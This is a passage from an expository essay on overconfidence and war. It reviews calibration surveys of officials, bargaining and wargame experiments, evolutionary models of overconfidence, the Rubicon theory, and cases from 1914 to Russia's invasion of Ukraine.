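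The officials' errors were also larger when they thought a statement was likely to be true. They were off by 33 points when they answered 90 per cent, but by only 22 when they answered 10 per cent, which suggests that they were too ready to believe statements put to them. The wording of the questions might have caused this, so Friedman randomly gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. Some judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements cannot both be true, so the average answers should add up to at most 100 per cent. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 per cent on average, and they exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, or that they tend to agree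 with the statements they are given.

A survey can make well-calibrated people look overconfident if it happens to ask about surprising facts. This is less likely with the forecasts, because nobody knew the answers when Friedman wrote the questions. He collected about 2,500 forecasts, on matters such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and the officials were even more overconfident about the future than about facts. However, the forecasts are a small part of the data, and one unexpected event can make many of them wrong at once.

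Officials seldom use percentages at work, so Friedman asked some of them to answer with the phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend. These officials were also overconfident, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

A short warning reduced officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the warning. Their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 28 for the other group, and this extra caution accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement. They still did worse on average than if they had answered "50 per cent" to every question.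 Each official took only one survey, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts.

### What overprecision would do to a bargain

Friedman's results show overprecision, not a bias towards one's own side. Most of his questions concerned facts about the world, and an official can be too sure about NATO's spending without being too hopeful about his own army. Overprecision alone need not make a settlement harder. Suppose the evidence supports a 55 per cent chance that A would win the war over the province, but both governments are as overprecise as the officials in the survey and put the chance at 80 per cent. With costs of 10 on each side, A insists on at least 70 and B will concede up to 90, so they can still settle, though on terms too generous to A.

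Overprecision is more dangerous when the two governments have different evidence. Suppose A and B each estimate, from their own evidence, that they have a 55 per cent chance of winning. The estimates add up to 110 per cent, but both governments would still accept a settlement that gave A between 45 and 55 per cent of what is in dispute. If overprecision raises each estimate to 80 per cent, A insists on at least 70 per cent and B refuses to let it have more than 30. A small disagreement that diplomats could have bridged has become a very large one, although neither government was biased towards itself.

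The tendency to believe whatever statement is under discussion could make two sides disagree even when they have the same evidence. Planners in A ask whether A's offensive will succeed, while planners in B ask whether B's defence will hold. If both inflate their answers as much as the officials did with the paired statements, the two probabilities will add up to 110 per cent, which would halve the range of possible settlements. Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to mutual optimism, but this is an extrapolation, because nobody in his surveys estimated the outcome of a war that their own country was fighting.

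### Players who expected to win

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and his colleagues, came closer to studying the decision to go to war. About 200 people on networked computers played political leaders in a dispute. Before the game, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. On average, the men expected to place better than that, but the women did not. Players who expected to do best tended to do worst. The more overconfident players were also more likely to attack, and men attacked more often than women.

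Across all players, those with more testosterone expected to do better, but testosterone did not predict confidence among the men alone or among the women alone. Since men have much more testosterone than women, the overall pattern could have come from another difference between the sexes, such as upbringing or experience with games.

Later research has not strengthened the case for testosterone. Some researchers use the ratio of the index finger's length to the ring finger's as a rough marker of exposure before birth, with a low ratio indicating more testosterone. In *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016) asked people to predict their scores on a short reasoning test. Men with low ratios were more overconfident than other men when they were not paid for accuracy, but less overconfident when they were. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal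 Testosterone Exposure* found instead that the more overconfident men had high ratios, which indicate less exposure. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* reports an experiment in which men received either testosterone or a placebo. Testosterone had no detectable effect on eight measures, including risk aversion and willingness to compete, but overconfidence was not one of the eight.

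The difference between men and women does not appear in every study either. In Spamann's experiment with law students, men and women favoured their own side about equally.

### Rational people who look overconfident

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most members of a group can place themselves in its better half without anyone having reasoned badly. This is a problem for experiments that infer overconfidence from how people rank themselves.

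Suppose 100 commanders take part in an exercise. Fifty are good, and all of them pass. Fifty are poor, but the exercise is easy, so 30 of them also pass. A commander who knows only that he passed has a 62.5 per cent chance of being in the better half, because 50 of the 80 who passed are good. All 80 can therefore reasonably conclude that they are probably better than half their colleagues. Now suppose the exercise is so hard that only 20 of the good commanders pass and none of the poor ones do. The 80 who fail should each conclude that they are probably in the worse half. Moore and Healy described this pattern of easy and hard tasks.

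The commanders' probabilities still have to be right on average. After the easy exercise, 80 of them give themselves a 62.5 per cent chance of being in the better half and 20 give themselves no chance, for an average of 50 per cent. A higher average would show overconfidence. Experimenters can therefore avoid the problem by asking for probabilities instead of rankings.

Players in the 2006 war game predicted their own ranks. If they named the rank they thought most likely, the men's predictions could have been too high on average without any of them being irrational. But the players who expected to do best tended to do worst, which is harder to explain this way, because people who draw sound conclusions from good evidence should do better, on average, when they expect to do better. This result is stronger evidence of bias than the high predictions, though it comes from a single game.

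### Confidence and the choice to attack

Players in the 2006 game may also have attacked to win the game, not because they thought attacking was the best policy. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) therefore used realistic crises with no opponent to beat. They asked 130 men at a Californian university to imagine being the American president. The crises were the hijacking of an airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a coup that officers in a Latin American country were considering against a socialist leader. Each man chose between conceding, negotiating and using force, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed.

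The men negotiated in 56 per cent of their choices, used force in 34 per cent and conceded in 10 per cent. More confident men made more aggressive choices, but confidence explained only a small part of the differences between them (the correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was statistically significant for the three crises together, and for Afghanistan and Latin America separately, but not for the hijacking. General optimism about life was not correlated with aggression.

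Political views complicate the result. Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats. The correlation between confidence and aggression nearly disappeared within each party, although it was fairly strong among independents. Confidence still predicted aggression when the researchers controlled for how conservative each man was. When they controlled for party instead, in a smaller sample, the relationship was weaker and only marginally significant.

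The experiment also cannot show whether confidence led the men to use force, or whether men who had chosen force for other reasons said it was likely to succeed in order to justify their choice. Johnson and colleagues considered the related possibility that people need more confidence before choosing a costly option. They found this unconvincing, partly because Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats even when both had chosen the same option, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Because the crises were imaginary, nobody can say whether a given choice would have worked, so the experiment cannot show how much of the men's reported confidence was overconfidence.

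### Opponents who read the same file

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues designed a dispute in which neither side had private information about the case. One student played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages drawn from a real case in Texas, and each knew that the other had read them. A judge had also read the material and decided on an award, which the motorcyclist would get if the two students could not agree within 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each student $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close.

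In this dispute, the judge's decision corresponds to war because it settles the matter if bargaining fails, and the legal fees correspond to war's costs. The judge had awarded $30,560. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that in their earlier experiments the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'. The students had good reason to guess accurately, but their guesses still favoured their own side.

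Pairs that failed to settle tended to disagree more. In a new experiment with 49 pairs of business students, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in those that did not. Settling at the start would save the two sides a combined $50,000 in fees, which is more than even the larger average disagreement. After one failed round, settling would save them only $40,000, which is less than that disagreement. The same arithmetic applied to the dispute over the province.

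A combative student might both guess in his own favour and refuse to compromise, so these figures do not prove that biased guesses caused the failures. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer addressed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when the students learned which side they were on. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some learned their role before reading the file, while others read the file and guessed the award first, and learned their role just before they began to bargain. Everybody had the same incentive to win once the bargaining started, but only those who knew their role from the beginning could read the file as a plaintiff or a defendant, and they failed to settle more often.

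The likely explanation is that, as people read, they give more weight to the arguments that help them. Forming an impression of a case takes time, and someone who has already formed a neutral one does not easily replace it with a biased one. A general staff that studies intelligence reports to prepare its own campaign is like a student who knew his role from the start.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in 1995, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. A statistical analysis that included the new data shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success, because the result went in the same direction and how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for it. The original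 experiment probably exaggerated how much it matters when people learn their role.

Other evidence suggests that taking a side biases people quickly. Spamann had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one speaking for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as judge. He assigned most of the roles on the same day, and the students read a short summary before a ten-minute argument. He then asked everyone who would win in the Supreme Court, when the speakers had nothing left to gain from their side's success. More than half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had spoken for the defendant. The students who had acted as judges were in between.

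### Bargainers who look for their own weaknesses

If bias in reading the evidence makes bargaining fail, removing the bias should produce more settlements. In their experiment with business students, Babcock and colleagues asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before they bargained. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of less than $5,000 in these pairs and almost $22,000 in the others. Only one of the 23 pairs that had listed their weaknesses failed to settle (4 per cent), compared with nine of the other 26 (35 per cent). The numbers are small, but the experimenters assigned the task at random, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between disagreement and failure.

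In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, simply telling students about the bias did not reduce it or make them settle more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Spamann reminded some of his students to answer as neutral observers, and this made no difference either.

Friedman's officials, in contrast, improved after reading a two-minute warning. Excessive certainty may be easier to correct after a warning than bias towards one's own side. An official who learns that people like him are too certain can move all his answers towards 50 per cent without changing his mind about any of them, but a bargainer who learns that people favour their own side has to work out which of his arguments are weak, and he may not think any are.

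### Professionals with real stakes

Lawyers are a better comparison to a cabinet deciding on war than business students negotiating for part of a grade, because they professionally advise clients on whether to settle or fight. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name the least they hoped to achieve in a case that was going to trial and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. They knew the facts of their cases well, but the cases were not randomly assigned, so some lawyers may have taken a case because they already believed in it.

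*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California that compared the verdicts with the last offers each side had rejected. Plaintiffs got less at trial than the offer they had rejected in 61 per cent of cases. Defendants did worse by going to trial in only 24 per cent, but the mistake cost them more than a million dollars on average, compared with about $43,000 for plaintiffs. Like Van Evera's list of wars, the sample contains only disputes in which bargaining had already failed, so it exaggerates how often lawyers misjudge cases in general.

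Stark and Milyavsky also tested whether listing weaknesses reduces bias in people acting as lawyers. Among 468 students from twelve American law schools, it reduced bias in their predictions of what a judge would decide, but not in their views of what would be fair. Students who disliked ambiguity were more biased to begin with. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that a similar exercise did not help practising lawyers, and suggested that people with more invested in a real case may resist it more.

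The distinction between a likely outcome and a fair one also matters in a crisis, because a government may reject terms it considers unjust even if it expects war to be no better. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that bargainers' ideas of a fair settlement favoured themselves in a game where failure to agree led to a strike that was costly for both sides. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides chose different districts as a fair comparison for teachers' pay, and they failed to agree more often where the bias was greater. Autor notes that some negotiators may have chosen their comparisons for tactical reasons, so this study is less conclusive than the experiments.

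### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Friedman measured quick impressions, but governments also rely on assessments written by analysts, which superiors and colleagues may revise before they reach a leader. Friedman reviews three studies of such assessments, and their results are mixed.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (David Mandel and Alan Barnes, 2014) compares 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of a Canadian government intelligence office with what happened. The analysts were underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that all national security professionals are too certain of their judgments.

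The American results are mixed. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2022), Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the American intelligence agencies. The early judgments were very overconfident, but later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) examined 99 forecasts by American analysts on various subjects and found overconfidence on some, underconfidence on others, and poor calibration overall.

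These results may differ from Friedman's because of the time and care that went into the judgments. His officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, and he describes their answers as intuitions. The Canadian analysts were writing about their own specialty for a government that would remember their mistakes. Their profession may also reward caution, since analysts attract more blame for being certain and wrong than for being unsure and right.

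The Canadian study therefore shows that an organisation can produce forecasts without the overprecision that Friedman found. It is weaker evidence of how governments judge their own wars, because Canadian analysts forecasting events in the Middle East were usually not predicting the success of their own country's army. In a war, these judgments come from commanders who have prepared a plan and leaders who want it to work, and these people are more like the lawyers with a case to win. Leaders may also decide without a careful assessment. Friedman points out that senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

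### Whether groups correct their members

A leader's advisers might cancel out each other's errors if some are too hopeful and others too gloomy, but not if most of them err in the same direction.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues tested how groups handle several biases that make people more hawkish. One was the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. In three large experiments, groups were as biased as individuals. Groups with one member in charge did not differ significantly from groups whose members had an equal say, and groups with more varied members were no less biased. The researchers did not test overconfidence, so their results show only that discussion does not automatically remove a bias that most of the group shares.

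According to Friedman, other studies have found that groups can reduce individual errors, especially when their members hold different views and bring information the others lack. Groups whose members already agree may instead move to a more extreme view than they started with. A president who consults five advisers who already favour a plan may therefore end up more confident in it than if he had consulted only one.

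## Why overconfidence persists, and its record in past crises

Overconfidence is common even though it leads people into fights that they lose. One possible explanation is that it is beneficial on average, as it is in two models that Dominic Johnson, who ran the 2006 war game, has worked on with colleagues. Overconfident people enter some hopeless fights, but they also keep things that a more accurate person would have given up. Without such a benefit, we would expect evolution to favour people who judge their strength correctly, and war to eliminate governments that misjudge theirs.

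### When overestimating oneself pays

Johnson and Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009; final version published in *Nature*, 2011) models two rivals who each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each suffers a loss of c, and the stronger one takes the prize. A rival's average payoff is therefore p<sub>W</sub>(r − c) − p<sub>L</sub>c + p<sub>O</sub>r, where p<sub>W</sub> is his chance of fighting and winning, p<sub>L</sub> his chance of fighting and losing, and p<sub>O</sub> his chance of taking the prize unopposed.

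Each rival claims the prize if he thinks he is stronger. Each sees the other's strength with some error, and he may also overrate or underrate his own. If both could see each other's strength perfectly, the weaker one would never make a claim and they would never fight.

Suppose the prize is worth 20 and each side loses 10 if they fight. Everyone misjudges a rival's strength by 10 points and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. One man also overrates his own strength by 10 points, while everyone else judges their own correctly.

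Overconfidence helps this man when he is really 5 points stronger than his rival. Half the time, an unbiased person in his place would overestimate the rival by 10 points and give up the prize. The overconfident man's inflated view of himself cancels that error, so he always makes a claim, including in these cases. His rival contests half of these extra claims. He gains 20 from each uncontested claim and 10 from each contested one, because he wins the fight but loses 10 in it. An extra claim therefore brings him 15 on average.

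Overconfidence hurts him when he is 15 points weaker than his rival. An unbiased person in his position would never make a claim, but he makes one whenever he underestimates the rival by 10 points, which is half the time. The rival always makes a claim, so they fight and he loses 10.

His overconfidence changes his decision only when he is up to 10 points stronger than his rival, or between 10 and 20 points weaker. He gains 15 in the first situation and loses 10 in the second, so if the two are equally common, he does better on average than unbiased people. In general, an extra claim gains the prize minus half the cost of a fight (r − c/2) in the first situation and loses the full cost (c) in the second, so overconfidence is an advantage when the prize is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight. With a prize of 12, he would gain only 7 in the first situation and still lose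 10 in the second.

Johnson and Fowler found the same threshold, a prize worth one and a half times the cost. Above it, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates themselves by exactly the size of the error in judging others. When the prize is worth between a third of the cost and one and a half times the cost, overconfident and underconfident people can coexist, and an unbiased population is stable only if the errors are small. When the prize is worth less than a third of the cost, a population of underconfident people is stable.

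Another simulation used errors of varying size that follow a bell curve, which is more realistic. Overconfidence then wins out whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the damage from a fight. It can help even when the prize is worth less than the damage, because rivals often leave the prize uncontested. The threshold falls to 0.45 if winners suffer only a fifth of the damage that losers do. Unbiased people do best only at one exact ratio of prize to damage.

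In this model, overconfidence helps even though it doesn't deceive rivals, so any advantage from bluffing would be extra. The model also implies that the most advantageous amount of overconfidence grows with the error in judging rivals. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect the most extreme confidence where people know least, as with foreign cultures, untested leaders and new technologies, if the prize is valuable enough. If it isn't, they expect extreme caution.

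In the model, however, the rivals cannot divide the prize. In the dispute over the province, the stake was worth ten times what a war would cost each side, far above the threshold, but the two governments would still have done better to settle. The model may explain why people inherited a tendency to overrate themselves, but it does not show that the tendency helps a government that can negotiate. Johnson and Fowler also say their evolutionary claim depends on what our ancestors typically fought over and what they lost by fighting.

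### Bold states on a simulated map

In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated competition between 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state judged its strength by multiplying its resources by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 judged itself twice as strong as it was. Half the states started out overconfident and half underconfident.

In each round, every state collected resources from its provinces and estimated its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacked the neighbour it was most likely to beat by its own estimate, if that estimate was above 50 per cent. The states' true resources then determined the odds, and the winner took a province from the loser. When a state lost its capital, its remaining provinces became independent.

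In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, overconfident states came to dominate the map even though they fought extra wars against opponents that were really stronger. In all 162 combinations of settings tested, the typical surviving state overrated itself, on average by a factor of 1.6. Extremely overconfident states, however, did badly.

One reason overconfidence persists is what the researchers call the lottery effect. Suppose a hundred bold states, in a world with many cautious ones, each start five wars. Each war has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the state that starts it, and otherwise increases that state's territory by half. About 33 of the hundred survive, each with more than seven times its original territory. Together they hold about two and a half times the territory that the hundred began with, so the bold states gain territory on average even though two-thirds of them are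 destroyed.

A tendency to overconfidence that spread because it helped on average over thousands of small fights can still ruin a state in one large war. Someone who loses a few small fights can make up for them in others, but a state that loses its capital or its army may get no further chance.

Overconfident states also did well because several of them often attacked the same weak neighbour at once, forcing it to split its defences. They gained even more when the researchers made every state wait for a large advantage before attacking. Unbiased states then passed up wars they would probably have won, while overconfident ones fought them. When states were willing to attack at worse than even odds, the underconfident ones did better.

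These results depend on wars doing little damage. In all 162 combinations, the loser of a war gave up one province, and neither side suffered any other damage. When Johnson and colleagues made fighting destroy resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage grew. The simulated states also could not form defensive alliances, which would have protected the weak. The researchers do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states, since nationalist insurgencies, outside intervention and public dislike of casualties have made conquest less worthwhile. They add that the leaders who choose war often don't suffer its harms themselves, so even destructive wars may do little to remove overconfident leaders.

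### Crossing the Rubicon

Neither model explains why a leader's confidence would change as war approaches. Van Evera observed that governments often exaggerate an opponent's power in peacetime, yet are sure they will beat the same opponent when war begins. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) attributes this to a change in how leaders think once they feel committed to fighting. The theory is named after the Rubicon, the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war.

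Before making a decision, people tend to weigh the advantages and disadvantages fairly evenly. Psychologists call this a deliberative mindset. Afterwards people switch to an implemental mindset, in which they plan how to carry out the decision, pay less attention to unwelcome information, feel more in control and become more optimistic. Leaders may switch once they believe war is coming, before they formally decide on it.

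This rise in confidence could end a negotiation that had been going well. In the dispute over the province, two governments that each overrated their chances by 5 percentage points could still settle. If both became 15 points too confident once they began planning a campaign, no settlement would be acceptable to both, even though neither had learned anything new about the other. The theory also suggests that warnings and intelligence will have more effect early in a crisis than late.

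The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney tested the two mindsets in 1989. They asked some people to consider an unresolved personal question, such as whether to move to another city, and others to plan something they had already decided to do. Everyone then tried to turn on a light by pressing or not pressing a button. The button had no effect. When the light came on often, the planners thought they were controlling it, but the people who had been weighing a decision did not.

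Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, extended this to people's opinions of themselves and their future. In their first study, 81 college students either listed the likely consequences of a decision they hadn't yet made or planned when, where and how they would carry out a project. They then rated how likely they and the average student were to suffer misfortunes such as divorce and being mugged. Compared with the deliberators, the planners thought better of themselves and rated their own risk lower relative to the average student's. But the 22 students in the control group did neither exercise and filled in the questionnaire in a classroom, so it is hard to tell whether planning made people more optimistic or deliberation made them less so.

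A later study of radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, did not find the same pattern. People who had decided to test their homes for it felt more at risk than undecided people did. This is weak evidence against the theory, because people who already feel at risk are more likely to decide to test. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Mindsets Affect Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior*, also object that deciding to do something is different from planning how to do it.

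Keller and Gollwitzer repeated the 1995 experiment with 114 high school students and a better control group, which searched for the letter "m" in a Czech text under the same conditions as the other groups. The planners were again more optimistic about their own risks than the deliberators. In a second experiment, people inflated a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it burst. The planners took more risks than the deliberators.

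The evidence about behaviour is less consistent than that about beliefs. In an earlier experiment with imaginary gambles, the planning mindset made women take more risks but men take fewer, and another experiment found no difference. *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction* reports that planners expected to finish personal goals sooner, an error much like expecting a short war. However, a second study in the same paper found this effect only among people with little motivation to do the task.

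In 1968, Robert Knox and James Inkster found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse just after betting on it than just before. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, found the same among people playing games of chance at a Canadian exhibition. The horses and the games had not changed in between, so the likely cause was the commitment itself.

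The basic effect has therefore been replicated, though one of the researchers behind the theory helped with the replication, and students planning personal projects are very different from a cabinet planning a war. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) offers some related evidence about officials. It combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. Careful thought was associated with support for diplomacy, and gut feeling with support for deterrence. Johnson and Tierney make a slightly different distinction, since a general staff may think very carefully about how to invade without reconsidering whether to do so.

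### Two wars and two settlements

In *Overconfidence and War*, Johnson tested his argument on four crises. The European crisis of 1914 and the American escalation in Vietnam led to war, while the crises over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Cuba in 1962 ended in settlements. He compared the leaders' confidence in each crisis and concluded that positive illusions were stronger in the two that led to war. This is a better test than Van Evera's list of wars because it includes crises that ended peacefully.

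In 1914, governments on both sides planned to win by attacking. Kaiser Wilhelm II reportedly told German soldiers they would be home before the leaves fell. Russia planned to attack Germany and Austria at the same time. These plans fit Johnson's argument, but some military leaders were much less hopeful. Lord Kitchener, Britain's new war minister, expected the war to last at least three years, and Moltke thought Germany's chances would get worse if it waited.

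Vietnam is harder to interpret. The United States escalated in 1965 with sustained bombing and large numbers of ground troops, and failed to save South Vietnam. Johnson and colleagues describe the United States as certain that it could defeat North Vietnam. But when President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended the bombing that February, he put its chance of success between 25 and 75 per cent. He argued that it would be worth doing even if it failed, because it would show that the United States had tried. Bundy was not claiming certainty, and his reasoning suggests that fear of blame and lost credibility mattered as well as overconfidence.

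In 1938, Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population. British and French leaders greatly overestimated the German air force and feared that it would bomb their cities. At Munich they agreed that Germany could have the region. Their caution prevented a war that year, even though they had misjudged the balance of power. As in the case where B underrated itself, one side's pessimism offset the other's boldness. Germany occupied most of the rest of the Czech lands six months later, and war in Europe began within a year of the agreement.

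Overconfidence probably helped to cause the Cuban crisis, but the Soviet and American leaders both became more cautious once they faced a possible nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected to install nuclear missiles on the island before the Americans noticed. The United States discovered them while they were still being installed. President Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike, but his commanders could not promise that it would destroy every missile. After several days of debate with his advisers, he chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

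Four cases are too few to settle the question. If strong illusions occurred in two of the four crises but had nothing to do with war, there would be a one in six chance that those were the two crises that became wars. The crises also differed in other ways. A nuclear war over Cuba would have been so destructive to both sides that even overconfident leaders had a wide range of settlements available. Johnson's comparison cannot show how much of the peaceful outcome came from sober judgment and how much from fear of nuclear war.

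Hindsight is another problem. Historians know that the war that began in 1914 lasted more than four years, so they notice predictions of a short war and more easily overlook predictions of a long one. If Germany had taken Paris that September, they might now describe the same confidence as good judgment. The best protection is to use estimates that leaders wrote down before the outcome was known, as Bundy did, and to include the pessimistic ones. Hindsight can still affect how people read these estimates, because they usually know which crises ended in war.

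### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the RSIS commentary *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), Johnson argues that when Russia invaded Ukraine, it overestimated its own logistics, manpower and ability to seize Kyiv, and underestimated how hard Ukraine would fight, how severe the sanctions would be and how much help Ukraine would get. According to the LA Times' *Why did Israel miss so many warnings of the Hamas attack?* (2023), Vladimir Putin had expected the operation to take 10 days, but by December 2023 it had left nearly half a million soldiers from both sides dead or injured.

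Overconfidence does not explain why Russia wanted to attack. Johnson explains this with negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad news and possible threats more weight than good news. He thinks Russia exaggerated the threat to its security and was also too sure that a war would remove it. A leader can have both biases if he overestimates how hostile his enemies are but not how well they will fight. But a theory that allows for both fear and overconfidence can fit almost any leader who goes to war, so applying it requires evidence of what that leader believed.

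Like Putin, many outsiders overestimated the Russian army. CSIS notes that analysts foresaw the attack but were astonished by what followed. Western experts had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so bias towards their own side cannot explain their error. The visible evidence made Russia look much stronger than it was, which may partly explain Putin's error too. The plan may also have had a reasonable chance of working and failed through bad luck, although Russia's problems with manpower and supply lasted too long for luck to explain them all.

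Another explanation is that frightened subordinates misled Putin. In March 2022, American officials said that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly the war was going, and they may have been just as afraid to question the plan before the invasion. Even a leader who reasons well can be badly wrong if his advisers mislead him.

This explanation does not entirely excuse the leader, however. Suppose he thinks an invasion has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding quickly. If his intelligence service is right 80 per cent of the time and predicts a quick success, he should raise his estimate to 80 per cent. But if his officials always predict success when it is coming, and also predict it 90 per cent of the time when it is not, their prediction should raise his estimate only to about 53 per cent. If he still believes 80 per cent, he is overconfident about the quality of his information,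 and if he punishes bad news, he has good reason to suspect that he is hearing too little of it.

*Self-deception may seed 'hubris balancing'* (2023), a Hiroshima University summary of research by the political scientist Ryuta Ito, describes self-deception as the root of the overconfidence, anger and exclusive nationalism behind Putin's war in Ukraine. Ito sees the same cause behind American involvement in Vietnam. But few outsiders know what Putin's officials told him, so it is hard to tell whether he deceived himself or they deceived him. Russia Matters' *What Led to Putin's Blunder in Ukraine?* (2023) considers several factors that might have influenced his decision to invade, including a threat to what he saw as vital national interests. He could have believed in such a threat and still been overconfident about the invasion.

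If Putin expected to take over Ukraine in 10 days, he had little reason to accept any terms that Ukraine could offer, wherever his estimate came from. The source matters more for preventing wars, because honest officials could correct a misinformed leader but might fail to persuade one who doesn't want to listen.

### Leaders who expected to lose

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits poorly with any theory that leaders fight because they are sure of winning. An American oil embargo was draining Japan's reserves, and its leaders thought they had to either give up much of their conquest of China or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could fight successfully for the first six months or a year but had no confidence after that.

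A government can choose such a war without overestimating its chances. Suppose it expects to keep only 15 per cent of what it values if it backs down. If it fights, it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping everything, but the war does damage equivalent to 10 per cent whether it wins or loses. Fighting is then worth 20 per cent on average, which is more than the 15 per cent from backing down, so the government attacks even though it correctly believes it will probably lose. Psychologists have also found that people are more willing to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, and RSIS lists this aversion to losses among the causes of Japan's decision.

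Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they were too optimistic about avoiding one. They hoped to seize a large area quickly and fortify it until the Americans tired of fighting and negotiated. A historian who recorded only their pessimism about competing with American industry, or only their optimism that American resolve would weaken, would misclassify the case.

Dominic Tierney, who helped to develop the Rubicon theory, now puts more emphasis on fatalism. Weber (2025) reports in *What Drives War?* that Tierney argues leaders often go to war because they feel events are slipping out of their control and they have no alternative. This is partly compatible with the Rubicon theory, since both start from a belief that war cannot be avoided. But in the Rubicon theory that belief leads to planning, which makes leaders more confident, whereas a fatalist may attack without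 becoming more confident.

Leaders' private estimates of their chances in the weeks before a war could help distinguish these explanations. If the estimates rise after leaders come to see war as inevitable, though nothing has happened to justify it, this supports the Rubicon theory. If the estimates stay low and the leaders attack anyway, fatalism explains more. In 1904, the Japanese chief of staff told the imperial council that Japan had an even chance in a war with Russia, which it went on to win. His estimate was closer to the second pattern.

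### How often the side that starts a war wins

If overconfidence is common, governments that start wars should often be disappointed. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the side that started the war lost between a quarter and a half of wars since 1500, and a majority of those since 1945. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) estimates that states that started wars since 1648 succeeded militarily in about half of them and achieved their political aims in only about a quarter.

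These seem like poor results for governments that could choose when and whom to attack, but they do not show overconfidence, because nobody knows how likely the governments thought they were to win. Governments that won half the time were badly overconfident if they typically put their chances at 80 per cent, but well calibrated if they put them at 50 per cent and thought the stakes were worth the risk.

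Looking only at wars also leaves out demands that succeeded without one. Suppose a strong state makes 100 demands. In 60 cases it would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and its opponents give in. In the other 40 it has a 50 per cent chance, and its opponents fight. The state wins about 20 of the 40 wars it starts, but gets its way in about 80 of the 100 disputes. A state that judges its chances of winning perfectly can have this record because the opponents it would beat most easily are the most likely to give in.

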